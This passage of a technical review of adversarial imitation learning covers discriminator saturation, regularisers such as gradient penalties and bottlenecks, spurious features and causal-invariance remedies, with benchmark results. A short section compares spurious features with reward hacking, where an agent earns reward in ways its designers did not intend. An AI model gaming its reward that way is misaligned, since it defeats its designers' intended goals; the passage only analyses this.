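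Both are large shifts that call for different behaviour, and GAIL failed under both. As in the gravity tests, the policy that failed had already been trained. GAIL's discriminator would not have helped to retrain it, because a discriminator ideally outputs 0.5 everywhere by the end of training. AIRL also learned its reward under the expert's own physics, so it does not help a learner that can practise only under different physics. Restricting AIRL's reward to states also lowered its score on HalfCheetah with unchanged physics, from 1,840 to 892.

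### Human movement and simulated bodies

Learning from motion capture nearly always involves a change of body. The expert is a person wearing markers, and the learner is a simulated figure or a robot with different masses, joints and motors, so it may not be able to reproduce the expert's transitions.

Xue Bin Peng and colleagues introduced Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), the GAIfO-like method mentioned earlier, in 2021. According to *Feature-based vs. GAN-based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025), methods of this kind typically compare windows of two to eight frames. The windows need no alignment in time, so a single discriminator can learn from many unrelated clips. The discriminator's output rewards the learner for moving in the recorded style. Designers can add a second reward for a task such as reaching a target, so that the discriminator has to supply only the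 style and the learner can deviate from the recordings where the task requires it.

Other design choices bring the learner's data closer to the expert's. In Diwan and colleagues' version, the features describe each body part relative to the figure's own position and heading, so the discriminator cannot use the location of the recording. Episodes begin from randomly chosen recorded poses, so even an unskilled learner produces some data close to the expert's.

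Diwan and colleagues provide the most direct measurements of a discriminator in this setting. In addition to the frozen-policy tests described earlier, they altered recorded transitions by increasing amounts and fed them to the discriminator. Its output fell on average as the distance from the recordings grew, but the standard deviation was large compared with the mean, so two transitions at the same distance could get very different rewards. This is a particular problem for a learner whose body can only approximate the recorded movement.

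The discriminator may have reached perfect accuracy by detecting poor walking, so the test does not establish that the difference between bodies was the cause. The frozen policies in the test had trained on 0.5, 2 and 5 million samples, whereas the main walking runs lasted for 60 million. Repeating the test with recordings of a well-trained simulated figure would separate the two explanations, because the learner could then reproduce every recorded transition.

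Diwan and colleagues' alternative, NEAR, replaces the discriminator with a network that is trained before the learner starts practising and then stays fixed. NEAR adds random noise of 50 different strengths to the recorded transitions and trains the network to point from each noisy version back towards the original. The network also gives every transition a score that is high near the recordings and falls smoothly with distance. Scores based on strong noise extend far from the recordings, so they can guide a beginner. The method switches to scores based on weaker noise as the learner improves.

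NEAR's smoother reward did not produce clearly better imitation than AMP's. The average error in body position was 0.51 metres for both methods on walking, and 0.62 for NEAR against 0.65 for AMP on running. AMP had the lower error on the other four motions, including a stiff "mummy" walk learned from a single clip, where its error was 0.41 against NEAR's 0.66. AMP's error also varied less between runs on five of the six motions, which is surprising given its noisy rewards. NEAR came closer to the smoothness of the recorded movement on four of the six. A policy can therefore imitate well even when its discriminator is unstable, at least when the features and starting poses suit the task.

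### Claims about features and saturation

Li and colleagues compare adversarial methods with an older approach they call feature-based. In DeepMimic, its best-known example, the reward depends on the distance between the learner's pose and the recorded pose for the same moment. A learner with a slightly different body still gets most of the reward for coming close. But the learner has to follow a particular recording step by step, which makes it hard to depart from it when a task requires that.

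They warn that an adversarial discriminator can saturate early in training, which is a particular problem on rough terrain and in manipulation. They also argue that adversarial methods still depend on hand-made features, because someone has to choose the discriminator's inputs. With too few inputs, the discriminator misses differences that matter, and with too many, it overfits and saturates. The scale of the inputs also acts as a hidden set of weights, because larger numbers influence the discriminator more.

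The survey makes these claims about sensitivity without testing them in experiments. Its warning about too many inputs is consistent with Jaegle and colleagues' results with random bits. Its claim about scale is plausible for an ordinary neural network, but the survey does not measure how strong the effect is for a human and a robot body.

### Making the recordings fit the robot

Designers of real robots often change the data before training starts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Booster Lab*, describe such a process for the Booster T1, a humanoid robot. Raw human recordings can contain errors, and even clean ones may require joint angles, balance or forces that the robot cannot produce. The team prepares the recordings in several steps:

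1. They remove corrupted segments, smooth the rest and check that the feet touch the ground at the right times.
2. They map the human poses onto the robot's limbs and joints, a step known as retargeting.
3. They train a separate policy to follow the retargeted motion in simulation and record what the simulated robot actually does.
4. They discard clips with unstable movement, sliding feet, or frequent violations of joint and torque limits.

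Retargeting alone makes each pose possible, but moving between poses can still require more torque than the motors can produce. The third step addresses this by recording motions that the simulated robot has performed, which therefore obey its physics. These recordings play much the same role as the advisor in AILO, where a policy in the learner's own body also stands in for the original expert. But Chen and colleagues prepare this substitute before adversarial training, so they can inspect the clips and reject bad ones.

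They also make the simulator match the real robot more closely by measuring the motors' torque and speed limits and accounting for the rotors' inertia. These changes concern the later move from simulation to hardware, and can reduce the difference between expert and learner only indirectly, by making the simulated recordings more realistic.

Chen and colleagues compared training with and without the clips from the third step. With the extra clips, the discriminator gave the learner lower scores at first but higher scores by the end, which they interpret as closer imitation of the expert data. But each policy trained against its own discriminator and set of clips, so the higher scores may mean only that the extra clips were easier to match. Scoring both policies with the same discriminator, on clips that neither had trained on, would be a fairer test.

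With the finished policy, the real T1 ran at up to 2 metres per second and stayed upright after impacts from a 10 kg ball. Adversarial training on prepared human motion can therefore produce a usable controller, but it is unclear how much of the preparation was necessary, because the policy also trained with randomised friction, mass and motor behaviour, random pushes, and many task rewards.

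## What regularising the discriminator can and cannot fix

Researchers often regularise an overconfident discriminator, changing its training so that it becomes simpler, smoother or less certain. If the weaker discriminator leads to better imitation, the original was probably overfitting or saturating. The improvement doesn't show that the original relied on irrelevant features, because most regularisers change several things at once.

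### Limits on steepness

A function f is k-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than k times the change in its input:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ k ‖x − x′‖.

The gradient penalty pushes the discriminator towards this property. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give its loss as

cross-entropy + λ E[(‖∇D(x)‖ − k)²].

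The norm of the gradient with respect to the input measures how quickly the discriminator's output changes as the observation changes. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and k is the target slope. With k = 1, the penalty discourages slopes both below and above 1. It acts only at sampled points, so the discriminator can still be steep elsewhere.

Spectral normalisation controls the slope through the network's weights. It divides each weight matrix W by its largest singular value σ(W), which is the most that W can stretch an input:

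W → W / σ(W).

No layer can then increase the distance between two inputs. With common activation functions, the same limit applies to the whole network, so its logit cannot differ between any two inputs by more than the distance between them.

Limiting the discriminator's slope can keep the reward from saturating, but most of the permitted slope can still go to an irrelevant feature. Suppose, as an invented example, that the floor is grey (1) in every expert recording and blue (0) in every learner attempt, and that a measurement of gait is always 0.2 higher for the expert. The logit is a weighted sum of these two inputs, and its total slope (the Euclidean norm of the weights) is at most 1. The best discriminator divides the slope in proportion to the differences, giving 0.98 to colour and 0.20 to gait. Its output stays between about 0.38 and 0.62, so the reward does not saturate. But once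 the learner has reduced the gait difference to 0.05, the slope for gait is only 0.05. Without the colour difference, it would have been 1 throughout.

A gradient penalty can also help for a reason unrelated to irrelevant features. Many versions of GAIL train a critic to predict future reward, and a steep reward function is hard for a critic to learn. Blondé and colleagues prove bounds on how quickly the predicted return can change with the state or action. Without a limit on the reward's slope, small variations can compound over time steps and grow very large. An improvement under a gradient penalty may therefore come from a more stable critic.

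### Limits on information

The variational discriminator bottleneck restricts how much of the observation reaches the classifier. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, add an encoder that turns each observation x into a random code z, drawn from a Gaussian distribution E(z | x). The classifier receives only z. Training must keep the average distance between E(z | x) and a fixed standard Gaussian r(z) below a limit:

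E[KL(E(z | x) ‖ r(z))] ≤ I_c.

If every observation produced the same Gaussian r(z), the code would contain no information about the observation. The Kullback-Leibler divergence on the left is an upper bound on the information that it does contain. A weight β enforces the limit, and each update adjusts it:

β ← max(0, β + α × (average KL − I_c)).

The penalty strengthens while the code contains more information than the limit and weakens once it contains less. Adding a fixed amount of noise to the observation would not have the same effect, because the encoder adapts its noise to the data.

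Separating expert from learner perfectly takes 1 bit of information, so a bottleneck with a limit below 1 bit prevents it. Peng and colleagues set this limit, I_c, to 0.5 in their motion-imitation tests. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, the limit is 0.72 bits, which still allows an accuracy of about 95%. The bottleneck also tends to keep the information that best separates the two datasets. If that is the colour of the floor, the code can keep the colour and drop the gait.

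### Altered training data

A discriminator trained on images with random brightness can no longer rely on brightness. But someone has to choose which alterations to make, and that choice assumes that some features are irrelevant, so such data augmentation is not a general-purpose remedy. Random colours, for example, would be a poor choice when the robot must find the red block.

Augmentation must also alter the images in the way that the expert's and learner's images actually differ. Żołna and colleagues found that, even with augmentation, GAIL with early stopping did worse when the expert's gripper was a different shade from the learner's. Changing the brightness of a whole image affects the gripper and the table together, so a dark gripper probably remains recognisable next to a light table.

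Mixup blends pairs of examples and their labels. A blend of 70% expert and 30% learner data gets a label of 0.7, which encourages the discriminator's output to change gradually between the two. Unlike randomly changing the brightness, mixup needs no knowledge of the task, but for the same reason it can't single out an irrelevant feature.

### A comparison across 500,000 agents

Orsini and colleagues also compared seven regularisers in their large study, using eleven demonstrations per task and no added distractors. They varied dozens of other settings at random, so the ranking does not depend on one favourable configuration. Spectral normalisation did best overall. The gradient penalty did slightly worse, level with dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques from supervised learning. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay keeps the weights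 small.

Regularisation brought little or no improvement on the four easiest tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant). It mattered more on Humanoid and on tasks with a simulated robot hand, especially with human demonstrations. Smaller discriminators and lower learning rates also worked better with human data, and positive-unlabelled learning beat spectral normalisation on the two human datasets. Orsini and colleagues suggest that a discriminator can overfit more easily to quirks in human demonstrations than to quirks in a trained agent's demonstrations.

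An explicit penalty is not necessary in general. Blondé and colleagues claimed that their method could not learn without a limit on the reward's slope, but Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on all the same environments without any explicit regulariser. Orsini and colleagues point out that the claim was based on a single configuration, and Blondé and colleagues had restricted it to their own experimental and computing set-up.

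Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother, so their success supports smoothness as the common factor. But discriminators with no explicit regulariser did best at a learning rate of 0.000001, at least a hundred times lower than the best rate for the policy, which suggests a broader explanation. Slow training limits everything the discriminator can learn, not just its steepness, so all these methods may work because they keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the policy.

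The study provides evidence that overfitting to small or unusual datasets is a cause of failure. It provides little evidence about systematic domain shifts, because the demonstrations in most of its tasks came from a trained agent in the same simulator.

### Why general-purpose regularisation is not enough

Suppose every expert recording shows an upright walker on a grey floor, and every attempt by the imitator shows a stooped walker on a blue one. The task could be to walk upright, in which case the floor is irrelevant, or to reach the grey area, in which case posture is irrelevant. Because the data are the same for both tasks, a regulariser that uses only the data and the network produces the same discriminator, which cannot ignore the irrelevant feature in both cases. Identifying that feature requires an assumption or further data.

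Żołna and colleagues make this argument in terms of causal inference, where data alone often cannot distinguish a cause from a correlation. They add that strong regularisation can make the problem worse, because a penalty on complexity removes whatever is hardest to learn, and an irrelevant feature is often easier to learn than the behaviour. In their block-lifting task, a restriction severe enough to hide the two distractor blocks from the discriminator would probably hide the red block as well.

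Regularisation can still help in some cases, although the argument shows that it isn't guaranteed to. It should help when the irrelevant difference is harder to learn than the task, for example when the discriminator would have to memorise hundreds of unrelated patterns, but it should fail when the difference is simple and constant.

### Cases where it helped

Peng and colleagues' motion-imitation tests are the best evidence for general-purpose regularisation. A simulated humanoid had to reproduce a movement from a single motion-capture clip of about 100 frames. The table gives the joint-rotation error in radians, averaged over three training runs. The last row uses a hand-made reward that compares the humanoid with the clip directly.

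| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL without actions | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| With gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| With bottleneck (VAIL) | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| With both | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-made reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck cut the error by about half or more on the four acrobatic movements and made less difference to running. Regularisation was enough to cope with both mismatches in this test, a tiny sample and a human body that differs from the simulated one. But the discriminator received body measurements, which differ mainly in posture and movement and contain no background or lighting for it to learn instead.

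In a harder test, the humanoid had to learn to run from a video. VAIL succeeded, while GAIL and a reward based on pixel differences failed. Peng and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected each discriminator's output. VAIL's discriminator responded mainly to patches around the character, while the map for GAIL's discriminator showed less structure. This suggests that a bottleneck can make a discriminator respond more to behaviour without anyone specifying which pixels matter. However, the video was synthetic, and Peng and colleagues leave real-world video to future work.

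The earlier distractor tests also fit the argument. With extra blocks on the table, random image features, which probably obscure the exact layout, helped more than spectral normalisation. A gradient penalty apparently protected GAIfO from random bits better when there were more patterns to memorise.

The bottleneck's stochastic encoder, rather than its limit on information, may account for most of its gain over AIRL in a transfer test. Peng and colleagues used the bottleneck to learn a reward in a maze, then trained a new policy with that reward in the maze's mirror image. The new policy scored 74.0 with the limit and 62.3 with the same encoder but no limit, while AIRL scored −0.2. With standard deviations above 30 over five runs, the limit's own contribution is uncertain.

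### A discriminator that is too weak

Too much regularisation can also hurt performance. When Peng and colleagues fixed β at a high value, the humanoid learned faster at first but ended up performing worse than with the adaptive β. The reward had become smoother but less precise.

*KlaskTron-IL* may be a more extreme case. Its discriminator ranked the distances between peg and ball perfectly, but its logits varied by only 0.09. Under GAIL's original reward, the reward per step would be only 0.046 higher at the nearest position than at the farthest. Rescaling could enlarge that difference but would also enlarge the discriminator's errors. The learner drifted to the centre of the board and played passively, though it still outscored a cloned policy by about 1.36 goals to 1.

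To stabilise training, the experimenters froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the learner's data exceeded 75%, ran fewer simulations in parallel and gave extra weight to transitions in which a goal was scored. On 99.65% of steps, the trained learner's commands were at its speed limit, five times the expert's. A simple threshold on speed would have separated the two almost perfectly, yet the discriminator was only 55–60% accurate, so something does seem to have held it back.

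Freezing may contribute to the flat response but does not fully explain it. An accuracy of 75% is compatible with logits of about ±1.1, far larger than those in the distance test. Even an accuracy of 55–60% corresponds to logits of roughly ±0.2 to ±0.4 if the discriminator is equally confident about every example. Distance to the ball therefore seems to account for only a small part of a weak output. A run without the stabilising measures would show how much they contributed, but *KlaskTron-IL* reports none. It also treats the difference in speed as a confounder and does not claim that the flat output caused the poor play.

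The discriminator may still be useful for designing a reward by hand. *KlaskTron-IL* notes that the feature its discriminator had picked up, distance to the ball, was also part of the reward used to train the expert.

### Causal invariance

Ovinnikov and Buhmann add information that general-purpose regularisers lack by using demonstrations from several settings, such as different experts or laboratories. Their method penalises features whose link to the label "expert" varies between settings. The principle, invariant risk minimisation, comes from supervised learning. If a feature is relevant, the same classifier should be best in every setting.

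To check this, the method multiplies the discriminator's logit ℓ by a number w and asks whether a setting's loss L_e would fall if w moved away from 1. The total loss is

Σ over settings e of [L_e(ℓ) + λ × (dL_e(wℓ)/dw at w = 1)²].

This penalty measures how far each setting's data would move the classifier away from the shared one, whereas a gradient penalty measures how the classifier's output changes with the observation.

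Suppose the floor in laboratory A is grey in 95% of the expert's episodes and 5% of the learner's, while in laboratory B it is grey in half of each one's episodes. In the pooled data, the grey shares are 72.5% and 27.5%, so a discriminator that uses only colour learns logits of ±0.97. The derivative is −0.22 in A, where a larger logit would fit better, and +0.22 in B, where colour is uninformative. The two derivatives cancel in the pooled loss, but the penalty squares them before summing and adds about 0.095λ. A gait feature with the same density ratio in both laboratories would add no penalty.

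The method works only if the link between the irrelevant feature and the expert or learner label varies across laboratories. If the expert's floor is grey and the learner's is blue in every laboratory, floor colour predicts the label as consistently as gait does, so the penalty cannot discourage the discriminator from using it.

Ovinnikov and Buhmann suggest that stored data from earlier training rounds can also supply the variety of settings. This is doubtful when the domain shift is constant. As the learner improves, gait predicts the label less well, but the floor predicts it equally well in every round. Treating the rounds as separate settings could therefore penalise gait, which is the relevant feature.

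### Tests of causal invariance

Ovinnikov and Buhmann first tested the method on a navigation task in which each expert passed through a different intermediate goal. They tried four penalty strengths and four numbers of discriminator updates per round, with both GAIL and AIRL. They report a consistent benefit, but the penalty beat the unregularised version in only 16 of the 32 comparisons. With GAIL and two updates per round, every penalty strength did worse than no penalty.

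Results were better on the locomotion tasks. The table shows GAIL's scores with the policy trained using soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses stored experience.

| Task | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Causal invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,163 | 3,292 | 4,291 |
| HalfCheetah | 942 | 1,983 | 2,353 |
| Hopper | 3,080 | 2,819 | 3,316 |
| Walker | 3,129 | 3,076 | 3,705 |

These tasks had no deliberately added irrelevant features, so the gains do not show that the penalty reduces the effect of such features. With another policy algorithm, the gradient penalty scored higher on HalfCheetah, at 4,118 against 2,788.

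In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) then tested whether the learned reward still worked under changed physics. They learned a reward from ten demonstrations with noisy actions, altered the masses of the robot's body parts, and used that reward to train a policy from scratch. With GAIL's reward, the walker policy scored 328 without a penalty, 553 with a gradient penalty and 1,173 with causal invariance. The corresponding scores on HalfCheetah were 886, 1,404 and 2,366. Causal invariance had the highest average on all five tasks with GAIL, although its lead over the gradient penalty on Ant was negligible.

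The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because Ovinnikov and colleagues used each task's results to choose its penalty strength and tried more strengths for causal invariance than for the gradient penalty. They call this need for tuning the method's main limitation. They found no significant benefit during adversarial training, only when the finished reward was used to train a new policy. This conflicts with the earlier locomotion results and limits what the method offers an ordinary GAIL learner, which trains while the discriminator is still changing.

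The theoretical guarantees of invariant risk minimisation also do not carry over directly to a GAIL discriminator. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a paper on text classification, explains that these guarantees depend on the direction of cause and effect. They fit best when the features cause the label, as when the words of a text determine its topic. Ovinnikov and colleagues treat the label as a judgement of whether a transition is optimal, which the state and action could determine. But a GAIL discriminator's label records where the data came from, so a learner that walks perfectly is still labelled "learner".

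### The comparison with reward hacking

Ovinnikov and Buhmann compare the use of spurious features with reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. The comparison fits features that the learner can control, as when the walker heads for the grey area of the floor instead of improving its gait, but it fits less well for features such as the camera angle, which the learner cannot change and so cannot exploit. Ovinnikov and Buhmann say that researchers still need to establish a stronger link between the two problems.

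### Later causal methods

In *Invariant Representation Learning for Generalizable Imitation*, Jabri, Papadakis and colleagues built a version of GAIL that uses data from several settings without needing labels for which setting the data came from. One encoder extracts a state from each observation, and another extracts the remaining "noise". Training makes the state and noise independent, requires that the two together can reconstruct the observation, and keeps the state unchanged when small, deliberately chosen disturbances alter the noise. The policy and the discriminator receive only the state.

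Jabri and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots, adding three to seven misleading inputs computed from real measurements by a formula that differed between settings. Their method outperformed ordinary GAIL and four alternatives, including gradient reversal, in both the training settings and new ones. This is a more direct test of irrelevant features than the locomotion scores above. It still assumes that the relevant features stay the same across settings, and it measures the finished policy, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from a better reward.

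Other recent work requires explicit causal knowledge. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, give the example of a simulated ant in a maze. Wind affects both the ant's compass and its movement, so the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns in the demonstrations. When the wind changes, a learner that relies on the compass steers into walls. The paper's method uses a diagram of causes and effects to decide which measurements the learner may use, and it excludes the compass.

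Methods without this knowledge almost never reached the goal. A causal version of GAIL achieved 84.6% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, but only 13.1% in a large one and 0% with a humanoid body. Tagor and colleagues attribute the decline to long tasks, where the learner rarely completes the route and so gets little useful reward for its later parts. Causal versions of SQIL and IQ-Learn, two methods without a discriminator, averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate. Removing misleading inputs was therefore necessary in these tests, but not enough to make GAIL work.

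Two papers apply causal ideas to imitation without a discriminator. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) uses the history of an episode to correct for hidden influences on the recorded states and actions. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) learns which image features a cloned robot policy should use. When that policy received all the features, its success rate was 2%, which the paper attributes partly to irrelevant data and partly to a lack of training with the full set. Neither paper tests whether its approach would improve a discriminator's reward.

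### Remedies and what they assume

The table collects the remedies from this and earlier sections. For each remedy, it lists the differences that the remedy has a plausible mechanism for addressing, though the strength of the evidence varies.

| Remedy | Assumption or extra information | Difference it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, spectral normalisation, dropout, weight decay | The irrelevant difference is harder to learn than the behaviour | Chance differences in small samples, and undersampled factors with many values |
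| Variational bottleneck | Behaviour is among the most informative differences | Small samples and modest mismatches that would otherwise cause saturation |
| Data augmentation | Someone knows which alterations leave the task unchanged | Differences that resemble the chosen alterations |
| Positive-unlabelled learning | An estimate of how much learner data is successful | Successful attempts labelled as failures |
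| Constraining sets (TRAIL) | Frames known to contain no task information | Undersampled layouts and constant changes in appearance |
| Gradient reversal | Recordings of unskilled behaviour in the expert's setting | Changed colours and viewpoints |
| SeMAIL | Recorded expert actions, and distractors that do not respond to actions | Moving backgrounds |
| FORM | Irrelevant features change over time in the same way in both settings | Features that stay fixed during an episode |
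| Causal invariance | Several settings in which the irrelevant link varies and the relevant one does not | Features with an unstable link to the expert label |
| Causal diagram | Knowledge of which measurements affect which | Measurements distorted by hidden causes |
| Intermediate expert (AILO) | The learner can come close to the expert's states | Movements that the learner's body or physics rules out |
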